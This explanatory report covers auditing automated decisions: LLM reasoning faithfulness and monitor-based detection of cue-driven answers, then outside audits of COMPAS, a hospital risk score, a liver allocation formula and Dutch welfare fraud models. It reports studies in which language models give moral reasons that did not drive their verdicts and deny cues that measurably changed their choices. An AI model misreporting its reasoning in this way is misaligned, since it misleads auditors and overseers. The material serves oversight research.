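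Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Showing it the reasoning along with the question and answer raised its AUROC by at most 0.02 when the cue came from the user, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning. Auditors therefore have grounds to request the reasoning, but little basis for relying on it alone.

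### Scoring moral reasoning against expert criteria

The cue tests mostly use questions with a correct answer, but moral dilemmas may have several defensible answers. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. It contains 1,000 scenarios in which either a person asks for advice or an AI system must act. In one, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

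The project recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. They wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critically harmful element to +3 for a critically important one. A language model then checked which criteria the reasoning met. The table shows the results for 14 models on the 500 public scenarios.

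| What the criteria assess | Average share satisfied | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant moral considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

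The models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing considerations. The high score for avoiding harm may partly reflect the scoring method, because a model satisfies a negatively weighted criterion by leaving out the bad advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 26.9 percent on weighing considerations. In one case, it failed to connect students' over-reliance on an AI chess tutor with worse results in their next tournament.

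To check whether the criteria favoured one side, the researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments received similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. An auditor could therefore use criteria like these to criticise a model's reasoning without first deciding which verdict is right.

The comparison between models is less reliable. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer, and *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The scores for closed models also generally come from summaries of their reasoning. A low score may therefore mean that the text omitted a consideration the model did use.

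A high score has the opposite problem, because a model may write about a consideration that had no effect on its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models give sophisticated moral justifications that don't match their choices, and suggests that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models give for their judgements, but cautions that a model's stated grounds are not evidence of what caused its output.

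### Testing whether the stated reason drives the verdict

Researchers can test whether a reason matters by changing the fact it refers to and seeing whether the verdict changes. Freedman and Toni (2026) did this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* with choices between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how readily patients keep taking them. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

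The researchers fitted a weighted sum to 400 choice problems for each model and subject, then used it to predict the model's choices on new problems. The predictions were right 80.4 percent of the time. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice matched the one the model named in only 61.0 percent of cases. In a hospital version with six attributes, the figures were 64.4 percent for GPT-5-mini and 56.0 percent for Qwen3-14B.

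To test whether the weighted sum or the models' own accounts were more accurate, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the weighted sum changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the one the model had named. The stated reason often had some effect, but usually less than another attribute. The two disagreed in 11 percent of cases where one attribute clearly dominated and in 42 percent of close calls.

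*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) applied a similar approach to a moral question. In the scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. In some versions the researchers varied whether that patient had stopped the habit after diagnosis, and in others whether the patient had known the risk. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations and compared the answers with those of human participants in an earlier study.

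On a five-point scale, models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. The models' answers may still have been faithful, since they also said that allocating by behaviour would be unfair. But an auditor who read only the statements about responsibility would have predicted the wrong allocation. Whether a patient had known the risk affected the models' judgements of responsibility more strongly than it affected people's.

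In other experiments, models changed their moral choices even though the morally relevant facts stayed the same. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two groups to save from death. They then added a cue favouring one group or the other, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the original question.

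Some cues backfired and made the model choose the favoured group less often. For a sample of these choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether it had succeeded. In 78 percent of the backfire cases, the model identified the cue but replied that it had made no difference. Any one of these denials could be true, because the model might have made that choice anyway, but they can't all be true, since the cue measurably changed the overall pattern. DeepSeek was an exception and usually acknowledged that the cue had pushed it the other way.

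The layout of a question can affect a model's moral judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the position of the instructions and the order of the possible responses, neither of which adds moral evidence. Four reasoning models, including Claude with extended thinking, remained sensitive to these changes. If moving an instruction reverses a model's verdict, the moral reasons the model gives can't fully explain how it reached that verdict.

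There is weaker evidence that models respond to moral pressure without judging its merits. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found that nine older models gave in to pressure on moral questions about 37 percent of the time, whether the pressure was towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3 percent of two-option questions, which is no better than chance. The results may therefore reflect the benchmark or the question format as much as the models.

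### A worked example with one hospital bed

Suppose a hospital asks a language model which of two patients should get its last intensive-care bed. With the bed, patient A has a 70 percent chance of survival and patient B has 50 percent. B's notes also record heavy drinking. The model recommends A and gives A's better chance of survival as its reason.

The auditor writes four versions of the case, with and without the difference in survival and with and without the drinking. Each version states that the survival estimates already take drinking into account, because otherwise the model could reasonably treat drinking as further medical evidence. The auditor runs each version 100 times and swaps the order of the patients in half the runs. The table uses invented figures to show how often the model might recommend A.

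| | B drinks heavily | Neither drinks heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A has the better chance of survival | 92% | 56% |
| Both have the same chance | 88% | 50% |

Removing the drinking from the original case lowers the model's support for A by 36 points (95 percent confidence interval about 25 to 47). The model did not mention the drinking, which accounts for most of its preference for A. Making the survival chances equal, which removes the reason the model gave, lowers support by only 4 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 12), so that reason may have had no effect.

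The auditor needs only black-box access for this test, but should use the hospital's actual instructions to the model and repeat the test with many pairs of patients. Since Gema and colleagues found that models disclosed cues less when the cues came through tools, some versions should mention the drinking in notes that the model retrieves. Real models might also recommend a lottery, as most did in the kidney experiment, and the auditor would have to record that as a separate outcome. The test can show that drinking affects the recommendation, but it can't show whether drinking should affect it.

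### Comparing the reasoning with the internal computation

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal computation produces its output. With white-box access, an auditor could look for computation that links the words "heavy drinking" in the notes to the recommendation of patient A, even if the written reasoning discusses only survival. This differs from detecting lies from activations, because an explanation can be wrong without any attempt to deceive.

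*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses a technique called circuit tracing to compare a model's internal steps with its stated ones. The researchers replace part of the model with a more readable approximation, which breaks dense activations into a smaller number of active features. They then draw a graph linking the words in the prompt, the features and the candidates for the next token. Each link is weighted by an estimate of how much one element contributed to another. They trace selected tokens in the written reasoning to get a small graph for each sentence, then look for discrepancies between the graph and the text.

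In the hospital case, the graph for a sentence about survival might be dominated by features related to alcohol. That would give the auditor a specific suspicion to test, but it wouldn't prove that the model had penalised the patient for drinking, because the same features could be active when it processes information about liver damage. The graph also describes the approximation, which may work differently from the original model, and covers only one prompt. Someone still has to interpret the features, and Anthropic acknowledges that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves".

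*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the content of a model's internal states and written reasoning changes from beginning to end. The two change in more similar ways when the reasoning is faithful, especially near the end. But the method compares them along a direction that separates faithful from unfaithful examples, so it requires correctly labelled examples.

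An auditor can make a more direct comparison with Anthropic's tool for turning activations into sentences, by reading its output beside the model's stated reasons. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the tool, the descriptions it produces vary with the layer examined. The post also warns that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models could learn to get such descriptions from the tool, which would make it less useful for audits.

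Editing the case is currently the more dependable way to check a stated reason, because the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict the effect of an edit. Tracing may be more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know which fact to edit. If tracing points to the drinking, for example, the auditor can remove that line from the notes and rerun the case.

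## Outside audits of risk scores in courts and hospitals

In the experiments, researchers decided what an auditor could see, but auditors of scores already in use have been limited to the information they could obtain. Auditors of the COMPAS court score had a list of results and some public criminal records, while auditors of a hospital score had the model's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. This difference in access largely explains why outsiders still can't say exactly how COMPAS works, although they know why the hospital score put Black patients at a disadvantage.

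### What ProPublica could test

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its best-known score ranks defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of the score in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial.

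ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and looked up their later arrests in public records, matching people by name and date of birth, with an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases. The reporters had less than black-box access because they could not choose the inputs, but they had records of each person's later arrests, which an auditor who can only query the system lacks.

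The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
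| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Share of new arrests that the score missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate was 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, far more than sampling error could explain. White defendants who reoffended were also much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have had a low score.

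The reporters could also test the developer's accuracy figures. Northpointe had reported that the score ranked two defendants' risks correctly 68 percent of the time. ProPublica got 63.6 percent using the three risk bands and 66.4 percent using the ten-point scores. Both are below the 70 percent that Northpointe's study gives as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data overstated reoffending, and that correcting a cut-off date lowers the two-year rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive rates barely change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The last row of the table is less reliable, because the extra reoffenders in the data make the flags look correct more often than they were.

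ProPublica's audit of COMPAS could not establish whether race itself affected the score. ProPublica used a regression to adjust for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. But the reporters did not have the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses. Arrest records also could not show who had committed a crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured reoffending rate will be too high.

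### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. The company held that a flag should predict reoffending equally well for both races, and in Broward County roughly six in ten flagged people of either race reoffended. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that the score was racially biased. ProPublica answered that the company was looking at the score as a judge would, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

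Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a score generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only a count of the people in each category. For a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate, the share who reoffend.

1. The number of reoffenders is *pN*. If the score misses a share FNR of them (the false negative rate), it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR).
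2. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number of people who do not reoffend is (1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. This would happen, for example, if the score caught 60 percent of reoffenders in each group and 60 percent of its flags in each group were right.

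| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 160 of 600, or 26.7% |

Two auditors can both count correctly and still reach different results, depending on what they measure. The share of flags that were correct is the same for both groups, but among people who did not reoffend, those in group A were one and a half times as likely to be flagged.

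Equalising the false positive rates makes the score unequal in another way. A court could flag fewer people in group A until that group's false positive rate also fell to 26.7 percent. If 60 percent of group A's flags were still right, the score would then catch only 40 percent of its reoffenders, against 60 percent of group B's. If the score instead kept catching 60 percent of reoffenders in both groups, 69 percent of group A's flags would have to be right, against 60 percent of group B's. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

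In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Using the white base rate in the formula for Black defendants, with the other two terms unchanged, lowers their false positive rate from 44.8 to 27.5 percent. The difference in base rates could therefore account for most of the gap, even if the score did not use race. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) makes a similar point with a model that uses only a defendant's age and is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

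The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone flagged a longer sentence. If the sentence is ten months longer, a Black defendant who would not have reoffended serves on average 2.1 months more than a white defendant who would not have reoffended (ten months times the 21-point gap). If a high score instead leads to support, such as help with finding work, the same gap favours Black defendants. Auditors could establish the error rates from the records, but the choice between the two standards depends on what courts do with a flag and whom they most want to protect from mistakes.

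### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out from the outside how COMPAS calculates its scores. They had ProPublica's data, some probation records and Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The guide describes the score as a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each of which combines items from the questionnaire. The researchers could calculate four of the 26 items behind the general reoffending score. They had no data on education, work or drug use.

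They worked around the missing items by looking only at the lowest score at each age. According to the guide, age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score, so the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no answers that add points. If the guide's formula is right, these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

They formed a bent line instead. Ten more years of age lowered the underlying score by 0.56 points among people under 33, but by only 0.21 points among people over 50. The researchers fitted this line to 100 people and had to assume that these people had the lowest possible answers on the items missing from the data.

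The bend in the age curve matters because age and race are correlated in Broward County, so a regression that mishandles age can attribute an effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a straight-line effect. That is not quite right, because ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. But three bands can't follow the curve closely either, so the objection still has some force.

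After subtracting the effect of age, the researchers tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. With one of their four methods, the typical error was 0.533 points without race and 0.524 with it. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known, but said only the score's designers could check this.

Northpointe's reply revealed a mistake that the researchers could not have found on their own. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, report that they had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts past arrests. Their first analysis had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal record, but they found a somewhat clearer one when they repeated it with arrests. On age, Northpointe replied that the guide's equation was an informal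 description and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. That reply is consistent with the bent line but doesn't confirm it.

Even the number of inputs was disputed. Critics often wrote that COMPAS used 137, the number of items on its questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls this false, because most of those items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs.

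The secrecy of the formula also made it hard to challenge a single score. Rudin and colleagues found defendants with long or serious records and the lowest possible score, but could not tell whether the cause was a data entry error or the formula itself. One prisoner found an error in their COMPAS form after a parole board turned them down, but could not show that it had changed the score. Northpointe kept the weights secret throughout, including during the Loomis case in Wisconsin, although by 2020 it was trying to publish its model under a patent.

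### COMPAS in a New Mexico jail

COMPAS is still in use, and its weights are still secret. Staff at the Bernalillo County jail use it to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security, a use that has had less attention than sentencing or release. Severson (2026) tests this use in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft prepared for the jail. Jackson and Mendoza, who also wrote Northpointe's reply to Rudin and colleagues, did the previous validation there in 2020.

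Severson had the jail's records of bookings, security levels and rule-breaking from April 2021 to December 2024. Excluding bookings with incomplete records left 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people, and 14.4 percent of these bookings involved at least one recorded infraction. Severson tested whether people at higher security levels broke more rules, allowing for length of stay, because half of the bookings lasted less than a week, which leaves little time to break a rule.

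These records let an outside expert test how well the score predicts misconduct at this jail without relying on the developer's figures. They don't show how a person's answers produce a security level. It is also hard to separate the score's predictions from the effects of using it, because guards may watch people in maximum security more closely, which could prevent some infractions and expose others that would have gone unrecorded.

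Staff overruled COMPAS in about 4.8 percent of cases, and Severson excluded these because the final security level was no longer the software's recommendation. Excluding them makes sense for testing the score, but it prevents the study from showing whether staff corrected the software's mistakes. The study mainly compares groups by age and sex, so ProPublica's question about race needs a separate analysis.

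### A hospital score that predicted the wrong thing

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Patients with high scores get this help, so those who score too low are at risk of harm.

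Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The researchers had unusually good access through a large academic hospital. They had the score's inputs and outputs, its target variable (the quantity the model learned to predict), and the patients' later costs and medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

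The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

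The gap arose because the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of medical need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less on average. Because the model predicted spending accurately, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

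An auditor who tested only the outputs could easily have passed this system. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average white patient at the 50th, so comparing average scores would have shown no disadvantage. The auditor could not have changed a patient's race and run the model again, because race was not an input. Checking the scores against costs, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have shown that they were accurate for both groups.

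Adding medical records would have revealed the gap in health, but not its cause. The model might have lacked data on Black patients' illnesses or given too little weight to conditions that are more common among them. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out, in a commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, that different causal explanations can fit the same data. Because Obermeyer and colleagues knew the model's target, they could test their explanation by changing the target. They trained three new models on the same kinds of input, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

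| What the new model predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital would have to decide whether the programme is mainly meant to save money or treat illness. People can debate that value judgment only if they know what the model predicts.

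The data also showed that human review corrected little of the disparity. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2 percent of those who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 percent. The doctors may have had reasons that the data did not record.

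The researchers suggest that Black patients may have cost less because of obstacles to getting care, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat them, but their data could not separate these explanations. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, which suggests it was not peculiar to one hospital. At the same scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

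The article did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. Within days of the article's publication, New York's health and financial regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was accurate, but the researchers had not disputed it. By then they were working unpaid with the manufacturer to develop better targets for the model to predict.

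### A published formula for allocating livers

Anyone can check some claims about a score if its formula is public. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has used a published formula to help decide which patient on the waiting list is offered a donated liver. The formula estimates how long each patient would live with the transplant and without it, counting only the first five years, and gives priority to those with the largest difference.

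In 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues explained how this limit can put younger patients at a disadvantage. Most people who receive a liver survive for most of the five years, so the estimates with a transplant differ little from one patient to the next. The ranking then depends mainly on how long each person would survive without one, and younger patients tend to survive longer. Two invented patients illustrate the effect:

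| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Years lived with a transplant, counting only the first five | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Benefit according to the score | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Years lived with a transplant, without the limit | 30 | 12 |
| Benefit without the limit | 27.0 | 10.5 |

The score ranks the older patient ahead of the younger one, who would gain far more years of life. An auditor can discover this without patient files by entering invented cases that differ only in age. ProPublica could not test COMPAS this way, and Rudin and colleagues had to infer the effect of age from the lowest scores in one county.

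Finding out how many younger patients died while waiting takes records of offers and deaths as well as the formula. Whether the limit is wrong also can't be settled from the formula alone. Forecasts beyond five years are less certain, and some people would give priority to whoever is likely to die soonest, regardless of age. The score was still in use when Narayanan and colleagues wrote about it.

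## Outside audits of welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports led an audit of Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. The journalists could run the model and read its training data, but they never learned which people had committed fraud. ProPublica, by contrast, had people's COMPAS scores and later arrests, but not the formula. Lighthouse later examined a similar model in Amsterdam. There it could also test outcomes, but only by sending its own code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals.

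### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, it used a model first built by the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by risk of fraud, and it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, but investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes and sifted through laundry. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

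Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It also sent the list of inputs, its performance tests and its handbook for data scientists, and it released the model when court action became possible. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The charts came in a web file whose source code contained the real records, without names or postcodes. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, stresses that the reporters got this key information by accident and that most municipalities disclose less.

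Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many decision trees. It had 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. An auditor can read one tree, but can't realistically work out how being a parent affects the score by reading all 500. The journalists therefore used the file mainly to run the model as often as they liked, which unrestricted black-box access would also have allowed. The code and training data helped them choose realistic cases to run.

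### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* sets out the method. To isolate the effect of gender, for example, the journalists took three steps:

1. They made two copies of the records of the 12,707 people in the training data.
2. They made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and left everything else unchanged.
3. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above a high-risk cut-off, which they set at the top tenth of scores in the original data.

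Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person with two children must also be listed as a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies. They also compared real groups in the data, such as parents and non-parents, to see how much of a gap came from the trait itself.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing the trait alone |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scores by a factor of 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
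| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to score high | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days ago |

Parents score high mostly because of traits that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, and only in small part because they are parents. Other traits partly hide the effect of gender, so an auditor who compared only the average scores of real men and women would have underestimated it.

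Being young also raised a person's score, and changing age alone moved the average from 0.45 to 0.559. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the journalists set all of them to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set them all to good Dutch. The model did not use origin as an input, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin.

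The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story produced with WIRED, applies the method to an invented person. A typical 30-year-old man ranks 16,815th of 30,000, and everyone above 27,000 is at risk of investigation. Changing his gender to female raises the rank by 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The result is "Sara", a single mother ranked 28,717th. The ranks are approximate because the journalists did not have all 30,000 real scores and simulated them from the average and spread that the city supplied. The traits also interact in the model, so the size of each step depends on the order in which the traits are changed.

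### What the training data revealed

Anyone who could run the model could have found that being young raised the score. The training data contained little evidence for this, since only 52 of the 12,707 people in it were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. Yet Rotterdam's own evaluation listed age as the most important input, with nearly three times the impact of the next.

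About half the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21 percent of recipients whom the city had picked at random. The city had chosen many of the other people in the data because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at one group, such as all the men in one postcode. The model may therefore have picked up patterns in whom the city suspected as well as who broke the rules. Its "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes. Half the records had the code 0 for native language, and the city did not know what that meant. Any written comment from a caseworker became a 1 and no comment became a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

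The leaked records lacked the column showing who had committed fraud, and the city refused to release it. The journalists established whom the model flagged, but without that column they could not compare false positive rates across groups or find out whether parents or young people really broke the rules more often.

They had only the city's own evaluation of the model's accuracy, which found the model 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 cases out of 100, checks on cases the model selected would find one in about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the city's accuracy curve and called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if the 50 percent figure is right.

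In 2021, the Dutch government told parliament that, according to Rotterdam, the city's internal auditors considered the precautions against bias well thought out, partly because the inputs included no protected characteristics, such as nationality. Officiële Bekendmakingen published the government's answers. But gender was an input, and Dutch equal-treatment law protects it, so the list of inputs alone disproved that claim. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

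### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would score new welfare applications and replace caseworkers in choosing which ones to send to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find a real problem in a larger share of those it investigated. That same year, a national scandal broke over a risk-profiling algorithm for childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

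The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each input. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not, and admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

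When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city supplied them immediately. The journalists soon found that they could not check the city's bias figures without data on real applicants, which European data protection law barred the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the remote execution that got round this problem:

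1. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, the source code and the technical documentation.
2. The journalists designed tests and sent the code for them to city officials.
3. Officials ran the code on the real records, which stayed with the city.
4. The city returned counts of right and wrong flags, and of right and wrong decisions not to flag. It broke these down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, for three sets of applications, before and after a correction to the model.
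5. The journalists calculated the fairness measures from the counts.

The journalists could check the model's behaviour themselves, because they had copies of it and could test it on invented applicants. But they had to trust that officials had run the code unaltered, on the complete records and the right version of the model, and had reported the counts honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering and notes that the results largely matched the city's internal reports, though the city supplied both.

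More troublingly, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate its split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but the journalists could not inspect the records to find out what had changed.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The newsroom found it time-consuming but thinks it could become a template for audits of public bodies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, still reports comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems, so uptake has probably been limited.

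### A bias that changed direction

Before using Smart Check on live applications, the city ran it on those from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
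| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to equalise the second of these measures because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The table implies that staff had judged 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these base rates were so far apart, the city faced the same conflict between fairness measures that arose in the dispute over COMPAS.

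The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which operators rarely do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

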